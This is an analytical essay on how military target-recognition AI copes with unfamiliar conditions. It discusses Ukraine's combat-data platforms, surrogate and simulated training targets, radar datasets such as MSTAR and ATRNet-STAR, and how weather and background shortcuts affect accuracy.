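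Peacetime collection can cover the classes of ship, the local sea and the weather, but however large the budget, almost all the ships in the pictures will be undamaged, and their crews won't be trying to survive an attack. Burning destroyers may therefore be as far outside the training data as tanks without turrets were in 2022.

### Can retraining keep up?

There is a decent case for trusting fast retraining. Probasco's evidence is independent of Manson, since it comes from her own team's interviews and a visit to an exercise. Soldiers told the team they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted and had worked with the developers to improve it quickly across different conditions. The corps ran development in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise that would expose failures. Ukrainian firms go further. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging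 AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how they train small models on small datasets. These models run on cheap chips, and the firms can retrain them quickly as the battlefield changes.

There is also far more footage of a peer war than in 2022. DefenseScoop's *Data from half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (2026) reports that developers can now train on that material, and CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* quotes a Ukrainian specialist who calls his country's labelled collection "essentially a universal military dataset". "Universal" seems too strong, because pictures of vehicles, drones and infantry in Ukraine should help a model a great deal in another land war against Russian equipment but very little in recognising a Chinese destroyer.

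The objection is that all of these repairs start after the model is already operating in the new conditions. In the 2026 war against Iran, by Manson's figures, American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 6,000 in the first ten days. Not all of those strikes depended on AI, but at that pace a repair that takes ten days arrives after thousands of decisions. Repair was also easier in Ukraine because the column sat on a road for days, the satellites above it kept working, and the United States was not doing the fighting. In a war with the United States, China could target the satellites, the radio links and the ships carrying the cameras.

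Still, some data for a new war can be collected before it starts. American intelligence had predicted the invasion of Ukraine. Russia keeps tanks in places where it snows, and satellites pass over them every winter, so the Pentagon could have had a test set of Russian tanks in snow before February 2022. The failure on snow seems to have come from not collecting available pictures. Wrecked tanks were harder to photograph in advance, although earlier wars had left some. Nobody can record in peacetime exactly how an enemy will jam a link or change its behaviour under attack.

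Retraining therefore works best as a backup to peacetime data that already covers the likely enemy's equipment, terrain and seasons. How much it can add depends on how long the war lasts. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, has said that he wants autonomous systems to gain him a month if China invades Taiwan. Overnight retraining could be repeated many times in that month, but a repair that took as long as the one in Ukraine may have taken would finish after it ended.

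## Why is labelled combat data scarce, and who can use it?

Few armies have footage of a war against a peer, because such wars are rare. The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage* notes that most countries have no footage comparable to what Ukraine has recorded since 2022. The United States has fought more often than most, but *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that American and Israeli combat data come largely from overhead surveillance and operations against weaker opponents. An American developer who wants pictures of armoured vehicles under heavy drone attack has to get them from another country's war or stage them.

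Even in a war, most of what the sensors pick up never becomes training data.

### Footage nobody meant to keep

Militaries film to meet immediate operational needs. OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system, started in 2022 to let commanders watch the feeds of all nearby drone crews on one screen. Its team began saving the video only after the system was running, when they realised it might be useful as a record of the war. By December 2024 OCHI had gathered 2 million hours of video from more than 15,000 crews, according to Investor.bg's *Украйна събира огромни обеми видеа от войната, за да обучава AI модели*, which relays a Reuters report.

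The US Navy has kept much less. Steckler and Winter-Levy report that its warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day. The chief technology officer of the Naval Surface Forces says the Navy captures "minuscule percentages" of this and therefore can't use it to train models. Similarly, the patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission, which frustrated the Maven team but made sense if the recordings were needed only for the mission itself.

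The combat footage that survives is an unrepresentative sample of the war. Crews point cameras where they expect to find the enemy, so the footage shows too few empty fields. It also probably includes too large a share of flights with a good radio link, because a jammed drone may send back no picture, and Steckler and Winter-Levy say that a large percentage of drone missions fail because of electronic warfare and other countermeasures.

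The format of the footage can also cause problems. Drones usually compress video to send it over a radio link, whereas a model on board the drone can use the camera's original picture. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Reuters that image quality matters because models learn to recognise targets from shapes and colours. A model trained on archived streams could therefore face a covariate shift even when it runs on the drone that recorded them.

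### The cost of a label

An engineer known as "Walrus", who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard, told Euromaidan Press (*9,000 drones, terabytes a day*) that the difficulty is getting enough properly labelled and cleaned data, rather than enough raw data. He counts labelling and cleaning among the most expensive and time-consuming parts of building a model. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works in Ukraine, emphasises quantity more and credits his system's performance partly to training on "millions" of videos.

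Arithmetic supports Walrus. Avengers Labs, the Ukrainian defence ministry's training platform, has about 5 million labelled frames. If video is sampled at one frame per second, that is about 1,400 hours, or 0.07 percent of the OCHI archive. At a minute per frame, labelling them would take around 40 people a full year. Labelling the whole OCHI archive at the same sampling and labelling rates would take 60,000 people a full year.

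Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so not every second needs a label, but someone has to choose the useful frames and know what they show. Almost anyone can label a parked car, but identifying a howitzer under a camouflage net takes someone who has seen one before. Steckler and Winter-Levy say that operators with direct combat experience annotate Ukraine's data. Their experience is an advantage, but an army at war also needs them for much other work.

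### Secrecy and separate owners

Combat video can reveal where a unit operates, how it fights and how it chooses targets, which is why Walrus calls security the primary concern. If an army classifies the footage, developers have to train their models on a separate network and everyone who labels the footage needs a clearance, so companies without cleared staff can't help.

Footage also has many owners, and they have reasons not to share it. Euromaidan Press found that battlefield data is often scattered across units and databases in both Ukraine and Russia. One analyst describes a Russian "patchwork" that mainly serves the higher command. Steckler and Winter-Levy point out that a country with valuable data may lose its leverage once it hands the data over, as may a contractor whose rivals lack its images.

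Developers can't tune a model against a test set they never see, which is why MIT Lincoln Laboratory wants evaluators to keep their test data to themselves. But a developer who gets back only a score learns very little. If a model scores 60 percent, the cause might be fog, a vehicle type missing from the training data or wrong labels in the test, and each needs a different fix. Evaluators could report a separate score for each condition without releasing any images. An enemy who saw those scores might learn when to attack, though, so the scores may have to stay secret too.

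People outside the programme can't check whether the test images resemble the field, or whether they came from the same flights as the training images. They also can't compare models tested on different secret sets. Take two firms whose models have the following accuracy:

| | Clear images | Obscured images | Share of clear images in the firm's test | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 92% | 52% | 90% | 88% |
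| Firm B | 94% | 58% | 50% | 76% |

Firm B's model is better on both kinds of image, but a buyer who sees only the reported scores would choose Firm A's. The buyer could avoid this by running both models on the same images. That requires an office that holds a suitable test set and has permission to run everyone's models on it.

### Avengers Labs and the Brave1 Dataroom

Ukraine lets companies train AI models on its combat data without giving them the data. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models on the Avengers Labs platform* describes a collection of 5 million annotated frames, most of them from DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battle-management system. The frames cover tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, including reconnaissance drones and Russia's Shahed attack drones. The ministry keeps adding new frames.

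Some press accounts misreport the 5 million frames as 5 million videos, which would be a far larger collection. The frames are also less varied than their number suggests. In Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, says that Ukraine's millions of annotated images come from "tens of thousands of combat flights". If 50,000 flights produced the 5 million frames, each supplied 100 on average, and many of those would show the same vehicle from nearly the same position. The number of flights is then a better guide to the effective sample size than the number of frames. A developer should also put all the frames from one flight in either the training data or the test data, not both.

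Companies can train models on Ukraine's combat footage but never view it, according to УНІАН's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, a summary of a New York Times report. A company picks a type of target from a menu, such as tanks in winter or trucks at night, and trains its model in a "sandbox", an isolated computer system on a cloud service outside Ukraine. Once the model makes few enough false detections and has few enough missed targets there, the company can load it onto a drone or ground robot. The data are free, but the company must give the Ukrainian army a licence for any software it develops with them.

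Livingstone, the Ukraine correspondent of Defense News, reports that the ministry also anonymises the data and delays their release to avoid endangering soldiers who are still fighting. The ban on downloads protects Ukraine's bargaining position as well as its secrets. Steckler and Winter-Levy observe that a partner who leaves loses the new data that would keep its models current.

The Brave1 Dataroom is a similar environment with a narrower purpose. Brave1, a government-backed defence technology cluster, announced it in January 2026 with the American software company Palantir. It holds visual and thermal images. Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, reports that it began with aerial threats, especially Shahed-type drones, and that only Ukrainian companies could use it because the data were so sensitive. The ministry has since announced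 that over 100 Ukrainian companies are using it to train AI models (*Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom to train AI models*).

These arrangements largely solve the access problem, but not all of the testing problems. A developer who can't look at the images can't spot a shortcut that a model could learn from them, and test frames from the same sandbox would probably contain the same shortcut. The ministry could reduce this problem by reserving flights from later months and other parts of the front, and scoring every company's model on them. This would also let buyers compare the models.

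An executive whose company has used Avengers Labs told the New York Times that its model had an error rate below 5 percent during training. Слово и дело's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026) describes this as a rate of false positives, while УНІАН's wording could include missed targets. The figure's meaning also depends on its denominator. If 5 percent of alerts are wrong, 19 out of 20 are correct. If the model raises a false alarm in 5 percent of frames and checks one frame per second, the operator gets a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. In either case, the figure comes from training, so it is weak evidence of how the model performs on the battlefield.

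### The 70 percent claim

The ministry makes a larger claim for its own detection system, which it says "detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time". It trained the system on the Avengers dataset and runs it in DELTA on more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, is more cautious, saying the systems "help identify" about 70 percent.

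The ministry's announcement doesn't describe the test design. It omits the number of streams behind the figure, the false alarm rate and how anyone determined the total number of targets. The last omission is the most serious, because a share of "all" targets requires a count of all targets. Suppose analysts find 100 vehicles in some footage and the system flags 70 of them. If another 50 vehicles were hidden under nets and both the analysts and the system missed them, the system found 70 out of 150, or about 47 percent.

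The claim still deserves some weight. If the 70 percent comes from live DELTA streams, it describes the system in actual use, which no held-out score can do directly. It would then be decent evidence of how much the software helps Ukrainian analysts who watch drone video. It would be much weaker evidence about a company's model that runs on a small chip inside a drone, even if that model was trained on the same frames. It also doesn't show that the Ukrainian system is better than Maven, whose figure is 60 percent, because the two figures come from different footage and may not measure the same thing.

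### The British agreement

Prime Minister Andy Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelensky signed an agreement in Kyiv on 24 August 2026 that gave Britain access to Avengers Labs. In April, Ukraine had already promised German partners data from DELTA, as Antoniuk reports, but Livingstone describes the British agreement as the first to open the training platform itself to a foreign country.

Under the terms set out on 25 September, the British Ministry of Defence will choose up to 12 companies by competition, and each must pass Ukrainian export controls before it can start, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). The first competition asks for models that help drones work when the link to the operator or satellite navigation is poor. More than 30 Ukrainian companies were already training models on the platform by that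 date, and Ukrainian forces were using three of the resulting products in combat. Denmark has since signed its own access agreement, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Denmark sign strategic AI cooperation documents*.

One of the British pilot projects uses Ukrainian data far from the front. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026) describes a system that uses AI to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor. The government plans to install it at a British defence site to guard against protesters and hostile actors seeking intelligence, and suggests airports and prisons as later uses. The soil, traffic and people near the fence will differ from those in a war zone, and most of the people will be harmless. Ukrainian data may help build such a system, but only a trial at British sites can show how often harmless people,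 such as dog walkers, set off false alarms.

### Whose war do the data represent?

The Avengers frames should match the coming months of combat most closely for Ukrainian units that fly small drones against Russian forces. Even for them the match is imperfect, because the frames are released after a delay and Russian crews keep adding cages and improvised armour to their vehicles. The match also depends on the task. "Jack", another developer for the National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that spotting a Shahed at long range is a different problem from tracking a quadcopter 200 metres away, and that each scenario needs its own evaluation. A good average over all 5 million frames could hide poor performance on either task.

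Other countries that use the data get a record of one theatre and one enemy, mostly recorded by small drones. Bondar warned in the New York Times report that the data may work less well in conflicts with other weapons and equipment. Steckler and Winter-Levy agree that battlefield data lose value as wars change, but argue that no peacetime exercise can reproduce the complexity of a live battlefield at this scale.

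Both points can be right, because training data and test data serve different purposes. A model can learn a lot from Ukrainian footage about smoke, damage and vehicles taking evasive action, and then need only a modest number of local images to adapt to another place. Test data has to resemble the images the model will process in use. A Danish company could therefore reasonably train on Avengers frames, but it should test the model on images from Danish sensors over the Baltic coast. The test should also include Danish military vehicles and ordinary civilian traffic, because the Ukrainian ministry's list of target classes contains only things its forces want to hit.

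## What can stand in for enemy equipment in training and test data?

An army that has no images of an enemy vehicle can film or simulate something similar, called a *surrogate target*. It may be a real tank bought from a third country, a plywood copy or a set of computer-generated images. Every surrogate leaves out part of the vehicle's signature, the pattern the vehicle produces in a sensor's data.

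### From captured tanks to civilian trucks

| Surrogate, roughly from closest to furthest | What it reproduces | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Captured or purchased vehicle | Shape, materials, some real wear, and engine heat if it still runs | Recent modifications, the enemy's stowed gear, crew habits |
| Allied vehicle of the same type | Nearly the same shape, materials and heat | National differences in armour, engine, paint and equipment |
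| Modified friendly vehicle | Size, movement, a real hot engine, a rough outline | The right exhaust position, hull details, radar echoes from the real running gear |
| Full-size replica | Outline and colour | Engine heat without added heaters, radar echoes without the right metal surfaces |
| Scale model | Shape from any angle | Heat, dirt, wear, fine detail |
| Computer-generated signature | Any angle, ground or weather, in huge numbers | Whatever the 3D model and the physics leave out |
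| Civilian vehicle | Real metal, engine heat, ground and sensor noise | Turret, gun, armour and usually tracks |

The best substitute depends on the sensor. An inflatable tank can fool a camera, but it has no hot engine for a thermal sensor to detect, and radio waves mostly pass through its fabric unless the maker adds metal. A simulated tank may be much more realistic than the inflatable one in radar images but less realistic in photographs. Scale models work for radar only if testers shorten the wavelength by the same factor. For example, to reproduce a 3-centimetre radar's image of a full-size tank with a one-tenth scale model, testers need a 3-millimetre radar.

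Armies also use replicas as decoys, so a model trained on replicas labelled "tank" learns to report decoys as tanks.

Even a captured tank can give misleading data, because on a test range it may stand in the open with its hatches shut, while a crew at war hangs packs and spare track on it and parks under trees. These details matter a great deal in radar. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay et al., 2025) lists turrets, doors and removable fuel tanks among the parts that make one vehicle's signature vary. Testers can stage such variations with a real vehicle, but only if they know how enemy crews behave.

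For optical images, developers often render 3D models of vehicles against varied backgrounds. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding synthetic images to real ones clearly improved detection, with both realism and variety affecting the result. Synthetic images work less well when they replace real ones entirely. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) reports that models trained on synthetic images often lose much of their performance on real ones, and attributes this to differences in the background, sensor and arrangement of the scene as well as in the object.

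### MSTAR, SAMPLE and ATRNet-STAR

Academic researchers rarely have access to classified signatures, so they rely on a few public radar datasets.

MSTAR dates from the 1990s and contains measured X-band radar images, taken at a wavelength of about 3 centimetres. Nine of its ten standard vehicles are Soviet designs, including the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, and the tenth is an American bulldozer. The standard split has 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images. Two of the vehicles come in three variants each, with small differences such as side skirts. MSTAR therefore uses real threat vehicles, the closest kind of surrogate, but as they were three decades ago, without the improvised cages that Russian crews now weld onto T-72s.

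SAMPLE, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019, pairs measured radar images with simulated images of the same vehicles. *IRASNet* (2024) counts 1,345 pairs. Half of SAMPLE's ten vehicle classes are Soviet designs and half are American, such as the M1 tank. In *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, the dataset's makers explain that they used photographs from the original collection to match the doors and hatches of each 3D model to the real vehicle, and that they checked parts down to the size of the radar's wavelength. The simulation still lacks dents, dirt and manufacturing variations, and its ground is flat and empty. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) notes that speckle, the grainy noise of radar images, is visibly different on the uniform simulated ground than on the real ground.

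This matching helps researchers isolate errors in the simulated physics because it removes most other differences. But it also makes SAMPLE a poor guide to how well simulation works for a vehicle that nobody has photographed up close. According to *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), SAMPLE's makers even shifted each measured image until the vehicle sat where it did in the simulated one. That requires knowing which vehicle is in the image, which is what the model is supposed to identify.

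ATRNet-STAR is newer and much larger, but it has no military targets. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, lists its 40 civilian types as 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special vehicles. The radar recorded them in five scenes, in two bands and at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the dataset's own paper, reports a total of 194,324 images and nearly two years of work. Shaya points out that this total counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems, so the real number is about 97,000.

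### What do results on cars say about tanks?

A model that recognises 90 percent of the vehicles in ATRNet-STAR could do better or worse on tanks, so that figure isn't a reliable estimate of its accuracy on them. Telling 13 models of car apart may be harder than telling a tank from a truck, but a tank's appearance changes when its turret turns or its crew straps boxes to it.

Findings about why models fail carry over better, especially when they hold for both civilian and military vehicles. Shaya found that networks partly identify vehicles by the surrounding ground in both MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR, so a developer of a tank recogniser has good reason to check for the same shortcut. A fix that works on cars is less certain to work on tanks, because turrets and strapped-on boxes may cause errors that didn't occur with cars.

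Civilian vehicles are also useful test data in their own right, because a tank recogniser will encounter many of them in the field. Real images of 15 types of truck directly test how often it mistakes a truck for a tank. Radar engineers call such look-alikes confusers. *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR* (Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, 2023) added the remaining public MSTAR vehicles to SAMPLE, partly to test models on confusers outside their known classes.

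### Trained on simulations, tested on measurements

*The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* reports that a network trained only on SAMPLE's simulated images did far worse on measured images than networks trained on measured ones. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) also trained only on the simulated images and tested only on the measured ones, but combined several methods meant to help networks handle new data. Camus and colleagues report that the best combinations reached almost 95 percent accuracy, but that this fell to 66 percent in a slightly less favourable scenario.

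Camus and colleagues, from the French company Scalian and the French defence ministry, set themselves a harder task by not adjusting their 3D models or surface materials to match the real vehicles. They took one model per MSTAR vehicle from the internet and gave its surfaces generic materials. They then simulated each vehicle every half degree around the full circle, at three depression angles, with two different simulators. MOCEM searches the 3D model for the shapes that dominate a radar echo, such as plates and corners, and calculates their echoes with formulas. Salsa traces rays as they bounce off the vehicle and the ground. The team kept everything else the same, including the training method, which randomly varied the noise, resolution and background to keep the network from relying on them.

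On measured MSTAR images, the networks trained with MOCEM reached 80.6 percent accuracy and those trained with Salsa reached 86.4 percent, so the choice of simulator alone made a difference of almost six percentage points. Training on both sets of images gave 87.9 percent, a modest gain that suggests the simulators' errors only partly overlap. Many of the remaining errors were confusions between similar tanks, and the networks labelled 20 percent of the T-72 images as T-62. If a user needs only the label "main battle tank" for those two, accuracy rises to 92.1 percent.

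In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) then looked at one possible source of error, the radar waves that bounce between the vehicle and the ground. They generated 21,600 images without these bounces, another 21,600 with flat ground, and nine more sets with rough ground ranging from tarmac to extremely rugged terrain.

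| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Measured MSTAR (Shaya) | Measured MSTAR | 99.1% |
| Salsa, no ground bounces | Measured MSTAR | 77.9% |
| Salsa, flat ground | Measured MSTAR | 79.4% |
| Salsa, one rough ground | Measured MSTAR | 82.3–86.4% |
| Salsa, nine rough grounds mixed | Measured MSTAR | 87% |
| Salsa, nine rough grounds mixed | Simulated by Salsa | 93.6% |

Performance was about nine points lower without the ground bounces than with the mixed grounds, even though the vehicles were identical. A surrogate can therefore fail because of how it interacts with the ground, and an engineer who inspects only the 3D model of the tank would miss that.

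The 12-point gap between 99 and 87 percent overstates how much accuracy a network loses by training on simulations instead of measured data. Measured MSTAR is an unusually easy test for a network trained on measured MSTAR, because the training and test halves show the vehicles on the same field from nearly the same directions, an advantage the networks trained on simulations did not have.

The 87 percent figure may also be somewhat optimistic, because the team had published results on MSTAR since 2022 and could see which changes to its method raised the score. The 2025 paper partly addresses this by reporting a single-blind repeat on other measurements, with different targets, a different radar and different viewing angles. The people who simulated the images and trained the networks never saw the test data. The results were similar, but the paper gives no figures for them, so the evidence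 for roughly 87 percent is good for MSTAR but only suggestive for other data.

### When training and test share a surrogate

The networks in the last two rows of the table were trained in the same way. They got about 6 in 100 simulated test images wrong, and 13 in 100 measured images. A test on simulated images alone would have underestimated their error rate on measured images by about half.

The simulated test was not careless. It used new viewing angles and freshly generated ground, and the team deliberately distorted the images to imitate the difference between simulation and reality. It still came out too high, for a reason that a simple sum makes clear:

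error on real vehicles = error on the surrogate + gap between surrogate and reality

A test on surrogate images measures only the first term on the right. If the simulator gives every T-72 the wrong exhaust pipe, the network learns to recognize the tank by that pipe and scores well on the test as a result. The surrogate then acts as one large shortcut, and more simulated test images would not reveal it. The same happens with physical surrogates, for example if an army films one modified truck for both training and testing.

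Only real measurements can reveal the gap between simulated and real data, so developers should keep some out of training. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025) trains on simulated images plus a small share of measured ones, and tests only on the remaining measured images because the simulated ones come from the same distribution as the training data. Camus and colleagues (2025) say that real measurements seem more useful for adjusting a simulator and validating a model than for training one. Developers would need separate measurements for those two jobs, just as they keep training and test data apart.

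The held-back set can be fairly small. With 200 independent images and a true accuracy of 87 percent, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, just narrow enough to show that 93.6 percent was too high. With 50 images it is about 9 points, which is too wide. But 200 views of one tank from neighbouring angles are far from independent, and they cannot show how much tanks of that type differ from each other. A few dozen views of each of several vehicles would make a better test set of the same size.

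An army that has no measurements of an enemy vehicle can simulate one of its own tanks, using only the same sort of rough information it has about the enemy's. It can then train a model on the simulated images and test it on real images of that tank. This gives a fair idea of how large the gap between simulated and real images tends to be, but it doesn't catch mistakes specific to the enemy vehicle, such as a wrongly guessed hull shape.

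### How testers approve a surrogate

American test agencies faced this problem long before they tested neural networks, because they have always needed surrogates for the enemy's missiles and tanks. The main official terms are *validation*, comparing a surrogate with what is known about the threat, and *accreditation*, approving it for a particular test.

The U.S. Navy's *Validation of Navy Threat Simulators, Targets and Digital Threat Models and Simulations* (2017) sets out how to compare a surrogate with threat data approved by an intelligence agency. Someone independent of the surrogate's developer leads the comparison, and the report must document the differences and explain how they could affect the test. Accreditation, which authorises the surrogate's use, is a separate decision from validation. The instruction was due to expire in July 2022 unless the Navy reissued or extended it,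 so it may no longer be in force.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves surrogates through each programme's test plan. DOT&E's *Threat Representation* ranks the options for space systems in order of preference: the actual threat system, an accredited surrogate, an accredited simulation and, as a last resort, a "white card" (an artificial prompt in place of the threat). The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) has since replaced the guidebook series that included this guidance.

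Current rules are stricter about evidence but still set no general threshold. The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) says that a target in a weapon test must be "operationally representative of the class of adversary systems" the weapon is meant to defeat. For simulated threats and targets, the department's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires the test organisation that accredits the simulation to set acceptance criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate. The organisation can accredit the simulation only after it has been compared with live data for the intended use and conditions.

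Fixing the criteria in advance is sensible because it stops anyone from loosening them after a bad result. Choosing what to compare is harder. Engineers can list a surrogate's size, speed and heat output next to the threat's, but a network may depend on something that isn't on the list. It also isn't enough for the images to look right. Camus and colleagues found their 2025 simulations hard to tell from measurements by eye, yet the networks trained on MOCEM images still misclassified almost a fifth of the real ones. In the 2026 experiment, making Salsa's rays ten times coarser changed the images only slightly but cut accuracy on real images from 85 to 81.5 percent.

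For a recognition model, a better criterion is the difference between its scores on surrogate and real images. A test organisation might accept a simulator if that difference stays below three points on vehicles for which it has both kinds of images. It would have to repeat the check for each new model, since another network may rely on different details, and whenever the threat changes. The Navy's instruction already calls for revisiting a validation when new intelligence changes what is known about the threat, which would surely include a report that the enemy had welded extra armour onto its tanks.

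## How much do terrain, season, weather and light change accuracy?

A tank that testers photographed in July can be harder for a model to recognise in January for two reasons. Snow, fog or a low sun changes what the sensor records of the tank. The ground around the tank also looks different in January, which matters if the model learned to rely on the ground as well as the vehicle. To handle fog, the developer needs foggy training images or a different sensor. A model that relies on the ground can fail even on a clear picture, and the developer has to break that dependence or train the model on the new ground.

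### What weather and light do to the target

Snow on a vehicle hides its paint and softens the edges and corners that a model may use to recognise it. A low winter sun lengthens the vehicle's shadow and can leave one side almost black.

Haze and fog reduce contrast exponentially with distance. If C₀ is the contrast between a vehicle and its background up close, a camera at distance d records roughly

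C = C₀ · e^(−3.9 d / V)

where V is the visibility, conventionally the distance at which 2 percent of the contrast remains. When visibility is 2 kilometres, a drone camera 500 metres from a truck still gets 38 percent of the contrast. If visibility drops to 500 metres, the same camera gets 2 percent. A score "in fog" therefore means little unless the testers also give the visibility and the range.

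Contrast in thermal infrared images follows a daily cycle. A truck's thin metal panels warm quickly in the sun and cool quickly after sunset, so a parked truck can look brighter than the ground in the afternoon and darker than the ground before dawn. In between, the truck and the ground reach the same apparent temperature and the truck nearly disappears. Engineers call this thermal crossover. A model trained only on afternoon footage has learned to detect bright trucks on dark ground, but that contrast is reversed before dawn. Rain and thick cloud weaken the contrast by evening out temperatures, although a running engine stays hot.

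Radar avoids most of these problems. Three-centimetre waves pass through fog and dry snow with little loss, but wet snow absorbs them, and wet soil usually reflects them more strongly than dry soil. *ATRNet-STAR* shows buildings and roadside trees casting radar shadows over vehicles, weakening the vehicles' echoes. Trees can also cause layover. The top of a tree may be closer to the radar than its base, so the top's echo appears nearer in the image and can overlap a vehicle parked in front of the tree.

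The size of each effect, in points of accuracy, is much less clear. Maven's accuracy reportedly fell from 60 to 30 percent in snow, but that drop doesn't separate the effect of snow on the vehicles from that of snow on the ground around them. ATRNet-STAR can't show how much weather changes accuracy, because its data come from flights made mostly between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., in light wind and without rain or snow.

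Landmine researchers have begun to collect more suitable images. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) describes two such datasets. AMLID has visible and thermal images of 21 inert mines, taken in two seasons and three kinds of light. *MineInsight* covers 15 types of mine and warns that gaps remain between sunny, snowy, arid and grassy settings. For military vehicles, a team could film the same parked trucks day and night. The difference between the noon and midnight scores would then come only from light, temperature and weather.

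### Recognising a vehicle from the ground around it

Researchers have measured the effect of the background more carefully, at least for radar. In a single-author preprint, Shaya trained a standard image network, ConvNeXt-Small, on four versions of the same radar images:

- the whole image
- the background only, with a black square over the vehicle
- the vehicle only, with everything outside the square black
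- a map of where the black square was, with no radar data at all

He tested each network on images masked in the same way as its training images, and averaged three runs.

MSTAR images, cropped to 128 by 128 pixels, show one vehicle in the centre. When a 96-pixel square covers the vehicle, only a 16-pixel border of ground remains visible. The network still identified the right vehicle out of ten 73.3 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing. With a smaller, 64-pixel square, accuracy was almost the same, at 74.9 percent, so the useful information isn't confined to the ground next to the vehicle. On ATRNet-STAR, which has 40 vehicles, accuracy from the background alone was 63.3 percent, against 2.5 percent for guessing.

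A black square could itself reveal which vehicle it covered, for example if bigger vehicles got bigger squares, so Shaya used one size for every image in a dataset. He also adjusted each image's contrast using only the visible pixels, so that a bright vehicle under the square could not darken the rest of the image. In ATRNet-STAR, vehicles sit off-centre, so the square's position might still reveal which vehicle was there. The network given only the position scored 5.2 percent. That is twice the guessing rate, so position does reveal a little, but not enough to explain 63.3 percent.

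The ground is probably so informative in MSTAR because of how its makers collected the data. According to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023), they often recorded all the images of one vehicle type against the same background, so a network can learn to associate a certain patch of grass with the T-72. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) found that the brightness of each vehicle relative to the ground around it also gives networks a clue, because it follows similar curves in the training and test images. Randomly changing the brightness of the ground made networks rely on the ground less, but its texture remained, and large models still overfitted to that texture.

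The standard split in ATRNet-STAR probably makes this problem worse because it assigns 70 percent of the images to training at random. The radar recorded the vehicles in four polarisations (orientations of the radio wave), so near-identical images of the same parked car can end up in both the training and test sets. Some of the 63.3 percent probably comes from the model memorising particular patches of ground.

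These scores measure how much a network can learn from the background, not how much a network trained on whole images uses it, since the vehicle alone was enough for 98.5 percent on MSTAR and 87.3 percent on ATRNet-STAR. In an earlier experiment cited by Shaya, Belloni and colleagues tested this directly by blacking out the ground for a classifier already trained on whole MSTAR images. Its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent, and to 27 percent when they blacked out the vehicle instead. Some of that fall may come from the black areas, which the classifier had never seen. Geng and colleagues ran a fairer test by putting different ground around the vehicles, and accuracy still fell to between 50 and 60 percent.

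### The warnings of 2004 and 2005

Radar engineers already knew this. Shaya traces the finding to two conference papers, Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005). The papers showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting ground that was identical in the training and test images, and they warned against extrapolating those scores to real conditions. Both appeared years before deep networks became dominant in the field, so the problem comes from the data and not from one type of model.

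The 2004 paper compared MSTAR with a dataset from the British company QinetiQ. The QinetiQ images have stronger clutter (radar echoes from anything other than the target) and show vehicles away from the centre. Most researchers could not switch to this dataset because it isn't public. More than half of the studies in the field still rely on MSTAR, according to the ATRNet-STAR paper.

Better networks seem to extract more from the background. With the same 96-pixel square over the vehicle, ConvNeXt scored 73.3 percent on MSTAR, while a small network that Shaya trained from scratch scored 61.8 percent. This is unsurprising, because the small network also scored lower on whole images, at 80.6 percent. But the gap means that better networks will not remove the shortcut while the data still contain it.

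A vehicle's radar shadow, the dark area behind it that the radar can't reach, carries the vehicle's outline. Heiligers and Huizing (2018) got 77.0 percent accuracy on MSTAR from shadows alone. The shadow is a legitimate cue on flat grass, but it changes shape on a slope and disappears into the larger shadow of a building.

### From open ground to city and woods

ATRNet-STAR has an official test for a change of scene. The network trains on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, which are fairly clean backgrounds, and must then recognise the same vehicles in a city, a factory and woodland. Shaya repeated his four experiments on this test.

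| What the network sees | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
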